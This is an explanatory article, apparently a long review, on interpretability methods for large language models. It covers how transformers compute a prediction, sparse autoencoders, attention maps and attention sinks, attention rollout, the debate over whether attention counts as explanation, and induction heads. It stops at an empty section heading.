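# Attention Visualisation, Integrated Gradients, Causal Inference and Neuro-Symbolic Hybrids as Ways to Make Large Language Models Transparent

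## The models and what transparency can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots and coding assistants work by repeating this operation many times. Nobody writes the rules by which the network arrives at an answer. Developers design the training procedure, which sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers it uses in its computations. Some older systems were easier to question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites the precedent of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s that followed explicit rules and could display the ones it had applied. A language model has no such rules to display. If someone asks it why it flagged a claim as false, it generates more text, which may or may not describe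 how it reached that answer.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms a human can understand. It separates local explanations, which cover one prediction for one input, from global explanations, which cover how the model works as a whole. Scoring a model's answers on a large test set provides neither kind of explanation. Two models can give identical answers through very different computations, as Barez and colleagues point out. One of them may rely on a shortcut that fails when the questions change.

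### One prediction, from text to logits

GPT, PaLM and LLaMA are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards but has the same basic parts as its successors. Suppose it receives the prompt "The capital of France is".

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into five tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It would split rarer words into several tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers that it learned in training, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. At this point the vector for "is" contains no information about France.

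Each of the five positions now has its own running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, and each layer contains an attention module followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both components take the running vector as input and add their output back to it. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$ add, then the vector after $L$ layers is

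$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

This sum lets a researcher ask how much of the final vector came from one component. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that, for any one input, the rescaling mostly reweights the contributions.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve of them. At every position, a head computes a query (like a search request), a key (like a label on what the position holds) and a value (the content available for copying). The head compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. A better match gives a larger attention weight, which is a share between 0 and 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's running vector. A head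 at "is" that gave most of its weight to "France" could bring information about France to "is", where the model needs it.

The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), applies a nonlinear function that pushes negative values towards zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. Attention mostly routes information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. In one plausible account of how the model reaches the right answer, MLPs at the "France" position add facts about the country, and heads in later layers carry the relevant fact to the last position. Nobody can confirm this account by looking at the architecture, and the real computation may spread over many components.

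After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "is" with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 logits, one raw score for each possible next token, which a standard function converts into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps " Paris", appends it to the prompt and runs the process again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 predictions. Most current methods for finding circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a behaviour, explain the choice of one token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that spans many tokens as a continuing difficulty.

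Newer models keep this basic structure but change its components. Many replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, a large set of MLPs of which the model uses only a few for each token.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as France or capital cities. One explanation for the neurons' mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The usual tool for separating features is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation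 $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many features. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, with $k$ often between 32 and 150. To name a feature, people or another language model look at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of features from large models, and ready-made autoencoders exist for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. But Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the output, and that interpretable features can turn up even where there is no superposition. A feature's label is best treated as a guess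 until someone shows that changing the feature has the expected effect on the output.

### What became of GPT, PaLM and LLaMA

How much of this an outsider can examine depends on what the developer releases. A researcher with the weights can record every activation, compute gradients and change the model's internals during a run. A researcher with only token probabilities can alter the prompt and measure how far the probabilities shift, while one with only text can just compare the answers. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for a few top-ranked tokens, but availability varies by model.

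OpenAI's GPT family is best known for GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose weights the company has not released. By October 2026, its entry in frontier comparisons was GPT-6 Astra, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Its weights are also closed. The GPT models that outsiders can download are GPT-2 and two models from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). These two were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (The Decoder, *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*), and both use a mixture of experts. They are text-only and show their full chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

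PaLM was a family of Google language models. Most developers would have used it through the PaLM API, which Google shut down on August 15, 2024, directing users to Gemini. The shutdown notice did not cover PaLM on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. By October 2026, Google's current model was Gemini 4, which was closed, as PaLM had been. Google does release weights for Gemma, a separate family.

Very little published work seems to examine PaLM's internals. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 explanation methods with the models that researchers applied them to. PaLM appears once, beside GPT-3, in a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt, which needs no access to the internals. The two methods classed as mechanistic, meaning they study the internal computation, were both applied to versions of GPT-2. Readers should therefore check which GPT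 model a claim about the internals of "GPT" is based on.

Meta's LLaMA was the open family of the three. LLaMA-2, with up to 70 billion parameters (also called weights), and its successors gave researchers much larger models than GPT-2 to study. In April 2026 Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from the earlier strategy. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said in August that it would resume releasing some open models. Meta also said its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. The first of these open models was Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, as Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* (2026) reported.

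Since then, Meta seems to have decided model by model. It released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, and according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) they are available only through the company's own interface and coding tool. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights for a model of 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for any one token. Meta's own licence for the model permits internal research, Lambert notes, but it imposes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies that deploy the model and have revenue above $20 million a month.

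Studying an open model provides limited transparency because the public usually uses a different one. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before release, and Lambert thinks it is most likely a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which already had a successor by then. Muse Glimmer is further removed because Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, here the closed Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). A distilled model may give similar answers without computing them in the same way. A circuit that researchers find in Glimmer is therefore evidence about Glimmer, and a reason to look for something similar in Muse Spark if Meta allows access.

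### Faithful or merely convincing

Even with full access, an explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely it reflects the model's computation. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable it appears to people. Utility is whether it helps them achieve their goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model.

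A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive "A dull plot and wooden acting. 2/10" and answer "negative". Suppose an explanation tool highlights "dull" and "wooden", but deleting both words doesn't change the answer, while keeping them and changing "2/10" to "9/10" changes it to "positive". The model was relying on the score, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. A user who trusted it would expect the model to handle reviews without a score, where it might fail. A faithful tool would have highlighted "2/10", even though that seems a poorer explanation of why the review is negative.

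This is why asking people whether an explanation makes sense cannot establish that it is correct. The same goes for a model's written reasoning. The chain of thought that gpt-oss displays is output text, and whether it matches the computation behind the final answer has to be tested separately. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Sun describes explanations as simplified approximations of a model's workings, so the practical question is what an explanation leaves out and whether the omission matters for the decision at hand.

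### The question each technique answers

The four techniques analyse the output for the France prompt in different ways. An attention map shows how much weight each head gives to each token. It might show that a certain head, at the position of "is", gives most of its weight to "France". This is true of the head, but it does not show what information the head moved or whether the answer depended on it.

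Integrated Gradients gives each input token an attribution score for its contribution to the logit for " Paris", so "France" and "capital" would presumably score high and "The" low. Such methods are fairly easy to apply to many inputs, but they only relate inputs to outputs. Barez and colleagues recommend them for auditing and debugging, but consider them insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation.

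Causal intervention tests which internal parts produced the output by changing them. A researcher could run the model on "The capital of Germany is", copy one activation from that run into the France run, and see whether " Berlin" becomes more likely relative to " Paris". If it does, that activation carries something the answer depends on. Of the three approaches, this one gives the strongest evidence about what happens inside an existing model, but it takes the most work and can easily miss a second mechanism that does the same job.

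Neuro-symbolic methods build the system so that its answer depends on explicit rules or concepts. In one version, the language model translates the question into a formal statement, and a solver, a program that works by fixed rules, derives the result. In another, called a concept bottleneck, the model must base its prediction on scores for concepts that people have named in advance. A person can inspect the intermediate step in both versions. The solver version can work even with a model that returns only text, whereas attention maps, Integrated Gradients and interventions on activations all need access to the model's internals. Neither version shows how the network produced the formal statement or the concept scores, and an error made there carries over into the answer, however well the later steps are documented.

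## Drawing an attention map and testing what it explains

The attention map of a single head has a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position it can gather from, and a darker cell means a larger weight. Drawing a map is easier than interpreting it, because the model already computes the weights and a researcher only has to save them during one run and plot them. The saved matrices do take up a lot of memory on long prompts.

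### From scores to weights

A head starts by scoring pairs of positions. It takes the query $q_i$ of the current position and the key $k_j$ of position $j$, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

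The sum stops at position $i$, the current one, so everything above the diagonal of the map is blank.

Suppose one head of GPT-2 Small, where queries and keys have 64 entries, processes the three-token prompt "The French capital", and the dot products of the query at "capital" with the three keys are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.665 for "The", 0.245 for "French" and 0.090 for "capital". Someone looking at these weights in the bottom row of the attention map would probably conclude that "The" matters most.

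But the weights are only the proportions in which the head mixes the value vectors. If the three value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1, their weighted contributions have lengths of 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09, so "The" adds the least to the head's output even though it receives by far the most attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting these contributions in place of the weights. They write the head's output as

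$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the output matrix that converts it back to the size of the residual stream. Each cell of a value-weighted map then shows the length $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Measuring after the output matrix matters, since that matrix can stretch or shrink a value vector before the model adds it to the running total.

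They tried this on BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the raw maps, commas, full stops and the separator token, which marks where a passage ends, received very large weights. In the value-weighted maps, their contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two largely cancelled out, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The correction therefore matters most for the tokens that dominate a raw map. It also showed that BERT gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while the weights had almost no relation to how common a word was.

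A value-weighted map still omits the direction of each vector, since it shows only length. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may lie in a direction that no later component responds to.

### Attention sinks

Large language models usually produce rows like the invented one above, with most of the weight on an uninformative first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term attention sink for a token that attracts a large share of the attention despite carrying little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports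 that, for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. If they go to a position with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, and otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the beginning token's the shortest. A dark first column in an attention map therefore often means that the head is adding almost nothing.

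Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces heads that mostly do nothing because they prevent over-mixing, in which attention layers blend information across positions until the vectors are too similar to be useful. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change altered the vectors at other positions much more when they had removed the beginning token. Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. These three models differ in more than size, but small models that the team trained also support the account. They developed almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens and many with longer contexts.

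Attention sinks do not seem to depend on the meaning of the tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they persist in sequences of random tokens, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink at the first position to the structure of causal attention, in which each token can only use earlier ones. This sink does not appear at every depth. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2.

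Anyone drawing attention maps of a large model has to decide what to do about the first column. Hiding it and rescaling the rest makes other patterns visible but also exaggerates them. If the sink holds 0.80, a token with a weight of 0.05 will appear as 0.25, so the caption should include the total weight that remained before rescaling. Deleting the beginning token from the prompt is worse because it can damage the model's predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had this token first. Removing it afterwards cut the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the tidier map would describe a model that no longer worked.

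*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some sinks have long value vectors and so change the output at many positions, which is a reason to check the value-weighted map before hiding anything. Some models have no sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with an extra gate that can scale down a head's output, so the head no longer has to put spare attention weight on a sink. Neither the standard version nor the mixture-of-experts version developed a sink in training on 3.5 trillion tokens. If the first column of the map is pale for one model and dark for another, the reason may be this design choice rather than the prompt.

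### Browsing the heads with BertViz

A single prompt produces one map per head, or 144 maps for GPT-2 Small and 16,128 for Llama 3.1 405B. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) uses GPT-2 and BERT to demonstrate BertViz, an open-source tool that offers three ways to look through these maps.

The model view is the place to start. It shows thumbnails of all the maps in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head, so a user can spot maps with unusual shapes and enlarge them. The attention-head view shows one or more heads from a layer in detail. It prints the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. Selecting a token hides the lines from all the others.

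The neuron view shows how a chosen token's attention weights are computed, displaying the individual entries of the query and key vectors, their products, the resulting scores and the final weights. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease steadily with distance. The query vectors were nearly the same at every position except the first, and a few entries accounted for most of the decrease, so this head's weights depended little on the text's content. The weights alone would not have shown this, because nearby words also tend to be related in meaning.

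Vig's best-known example concerns gender bias. Given "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", GPT-2 Small continued in a way that implied "She" was the nurse. With "He" instead, it continued as if "He" was the doctor. Vig found a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" while "He" attended more to "doctor", and suggested that this head might be a source of the bias. That is possible, but the same map would appear if the head only reflected an association that other components had already computed, or if the head's output had no effect on the model's prediction. Confirming what a particular head does requires further tests.

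Some people average the weights over all heads instead of inspecting each one. This gives a single map, but it mixes heads that copy information with heads that attend mostly to a sink token, and it can hide one specialised head among 144.

### Following attention through several layers

In later layers, the column labels become misleading. By layer 10, the vector at "France" may contain information from "capital" and other earlier tokens, so a head that gives weight to that position could be using any of it. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

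Rollout treats each weight as the fraction of information that passes from one position to another. It averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W_l$. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout then mixes that matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for "keep what was already here". Finally it multiplies the mixed matrices:

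$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Here is a decoder with two tokens and two layers. The first token can only attend to itself. The second gives the first a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing with the identity and multiplying gives

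$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token therefore contributes 37% of the second token's final vector, compared with the 20% shown in the layer 2 map. This total combines two routes. The direct route from the first position in layer 2 contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other route carries information from the first token to the second position in layer 1 and keeps it there in layer 2, contributing 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

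Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they blanked out each input token in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow through them. Its correlation was 0.70, but it needs far more computation on long inputs.

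This was a small model on a task where one word usually decides the answer. On DistilBERT, a pre-trained model further trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with a gradient-based measure were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These correlations are so low that the ranking of the three hardly matters. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the evaluation for comparing rollout with only one other relevance method, raw attention. The paper's alternative uses gradients to make the map depend on the class being explained. Rollout cannot do this, so it gives the same scores for why a model preferred " Paris" and for why it rejected " Berlin".

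In decoders such as GPT and LLaMA, later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so rollout favours the start of the prompt, as Abnar and Zuidema note. In the example, ten more layers identical to layer 2 would raise the first token's share from 0.37 to 0.78 without any head changing its behaviour. Attention sinks make this worse, because rollout would count attention to a near-zero value vector as information. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of positions that can attend to each token before using rollout on a decoder.

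### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019 researchers routinely presented attention maps as explanations of what a model had done. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether these explanations were valid. They mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. That layer passes a weighted average of the word vectors directly to the classifier.

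In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37. On messages about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the figure rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the LSTM lowers the agreement because it spreads information from every word across all the vectors before the attention step.

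Next they altered the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" in "what a waste of time", and the output was 0.01, meaning strongly negative. They found a very different set of weights, highest on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few words did change the prediction, probably because those words determine it.

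In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently applied a less demanding test to attention. They asked only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. Their main models weighted the words in each sentence and then the sentences in each document. They set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted label changed, then did the same for a random sentence. Across four datasets, zeroing the top sentence's weight changed the label when zeroing the random sentence's weight did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither changed the label.

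Part of the reason must be that long documents repeat themselves, so they kept removing items in order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by gradients. In every model with a component that mixes context, gradients needed fewer removals than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Without that component, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

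Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations with other measures but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights separately for each text, without requiring an actual model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation that fits does not make the first one false.

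They then ran four tests, again on single-layer LSTMs. In the first, they made all the attention weights equal. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention contributes almost nothing there, so being able to scramble the weights proves little. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second test, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies on its own. It was stable for short film reviews but varied a good deal for the notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights on those notes less impressive.

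The third test was the most inventive. They trained a much simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours, and told it how much to count each word. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should be no help. The fourth test was to train an adversary, a full model that had to match the original's predictions across a whole dataset while keeping its attention as different as possible. The simple network's F1 scores under each set of weights were:

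| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, so they carry some information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse except on the anaemia notes, where they stayed closer to the originals. Still, the adversaries matched the original models' F1 scores with clearly different attention, though not as different as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone seeking a single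 faithful explanation should be wary of attention.

The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Both accept that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention. Jain and Wallace's results show that an attention map cannot establish whether the model would have answered differently had it attended elsewhere, but the table above shows that the learned weights do carry some information about which words are useful.

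It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models, because none of these experiments involved one. In an LSTM classifier with one attention layer, all the information used for classification passes through a single set of attention weights, whereas a transformer has dozens or thousands of heads and a residual stream that lets information bypass any of them. The classifiers also chose among only two to ten labels, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith note that with so many options almost anything might change the top choice, so their test would need a different threshold. They add that multi-head attention could behave differently. A 2021 survey, *Attention, please!*, warned that the conclusions so far rested on few architectures and a narrow set of language tasks.

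The exact figures should therefore not be generalised beyond the small classifiers. The suspected cause probably does apply to transformers, since they mix context at every layer and the weak correlations on DistilBERT fit that pattern. However, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores input tokens in decoder models by how consistently they receive the maximum attention across layers. It reports faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. Attention may well contain enough information to rank tokens roughly, even if no single map can be trusted as an explanation.

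### Changing attention in language models

A more direct test is to increase a language model's attention to certain tokens and see whether anything improves. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this with function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation. They had found that average attention drops steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 50 positions back gets about 90% less than one 5 positions back. They thought function words might relay information across that distance, in which case extra attention to them should help.

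They added a fixed bias to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. With the largest bias, 2.0, average attention to function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They then measured whether the decline with distance shrank. In GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B it did not change significantly. In OPT-1.3B it improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short range and worsened by up to 1.5 at long range, with a net effect of about zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B it worsened by up to 5 points.

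But inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya attribute this to the extra position a new comma gives the model to compute something, whereas the bias only draws more attention to vectors that already exist. They conclude that function words help through what the model computes at those positions, and that average attention describes this process but does not cause it. The random words also went into random places, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of what was inserted from the effect of where.

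The null results also call for some caution. In the worked row at the start of this section, a bias of 2 on the third token would raise its weight from 0.090 to 0.422. The measured rise of 16% to 24% is much smaller, and Dangal and Shakya checked it only at a distance of five tokens, giving figures for two of the four models. At 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most, sinks might have absorbed the bias. The harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from two random seeds (repetitions with different samples) and was greatest with a bias of just 0.1, which barely changes the weights, so chance may explain it. All the models were base versions with at most 3.21 billion parameters, reading English Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens.

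A separate experiment tested retrieval without altering attention. The models read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three distractors. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Dangal and Shakya present this as evidence that the decline in attention does not predict retrieval. But the models whose attention had fallen further at that distance also retrieved less well: the drop was 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other two, so the comparison cannot settle whether the decline predicts retrieval. The bias experiment is better evidence, and it shows that one crude way of moving attention brought little or no benefit in small models.

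### What a map licenses a reader to say

The worked row shows that on this prompt, at the position of "capital", this head gave 66.5% of its weight to "The". This is a measurement and requires no interpretation. Combining the weights with the value vectors shows that the largest contribution came from the position of "French". Running the head on a few hundred varied prompts would show how often the pattern recurs.

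The attention map does not show that the model answered this way because of "The" or that it ignored "capital". The model may discard what a head moves, and a token with a pale column may have influenced the answer through another head or through a position that picked up its information earlier. Testing either claim requires changing the token or the head's output and checking whether the answer changes.

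Anyone given a finished heatmap, perhaps in a vendor's documentation, needs to know which layer and head it shows or whether it averages across them, whether it plots weights or contributions, and how the first column was handled. Without those details, they can't tell even what the map measures.

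## Finding out what an attention head does

A single attention map shows where a head attended on one prompt. To find out what the head does, a researcher has to observe it on many kinds of text and then explain why it attends to one position rather than another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, built around an interactive tool of the same name. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models.

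### Choosing a head and reading it on many texts

Luger and colleagues start with a scatter plot that has one dot per head. The axes can show the head's layer or any of several measurements, and heads with extreme values often do something a person can recognise. After picking a head, they read the texts on which it attends most strongly and note which tokens attend to which. They then collect the head's query, key and output vectors at the token pairs where its output is largest, and plot them with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects long vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. Separate clusters suggest that the head has separate functions. Because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on attention, they use PCA only to generate hypotheses. Finally, they split the head's attention scores into features to investigate why it attended where it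 did.

Outsiders can do much of this on open models. By June 2026, the website Neuronpedia had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, samples texts from each tenth of a head's activation range, so users can check whether weak examples follow the same pattern as strong ones. It ignores the first position when finding the largest weights, which should keep attention sinks from dominating the results. The last step is harder for outsiders because it needs a sparse autoencoder or a similar dictionary of features for the model.

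### Induction heads

The best-known role for a head is induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token at its previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that token (copying). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head would attend from the second "cat" to "sat" and make "sat" more likely. Using random tokens rules out heads that only complete common phrases.

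One head cannot do this alone, because the embedding of "sat" contains nothing about the word before it. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. The induction head's query at the second "cat" can then match that record. As this account predicts, Olsson's team had found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs.

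Researchers find such heads by computing an induction score. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) feeds the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second half, it measures how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, then averages the results. The paper counts every head above 0.3 as an induction head, excludes those below 0.1, and uses the shape of the ranked scores to classify the rest. HeadVis computes a similar average on ordinary text.

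These scores measure only prefix matching. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of a model back to the training examples that shaped them, tried a measure based on attention alone. That measure was worse at finding the examples that promote induction than one that also covered the head's output.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Doing the same to an equal number of other heads made little difference.

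Olsson and colleagues made the much broader proposal that induction heads cause most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence in large models, where induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two kinds are correlated, so apparent evidence for the role of induction heads may partly reflect the effect of function-vector heads.

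### Splitting an attention score into features

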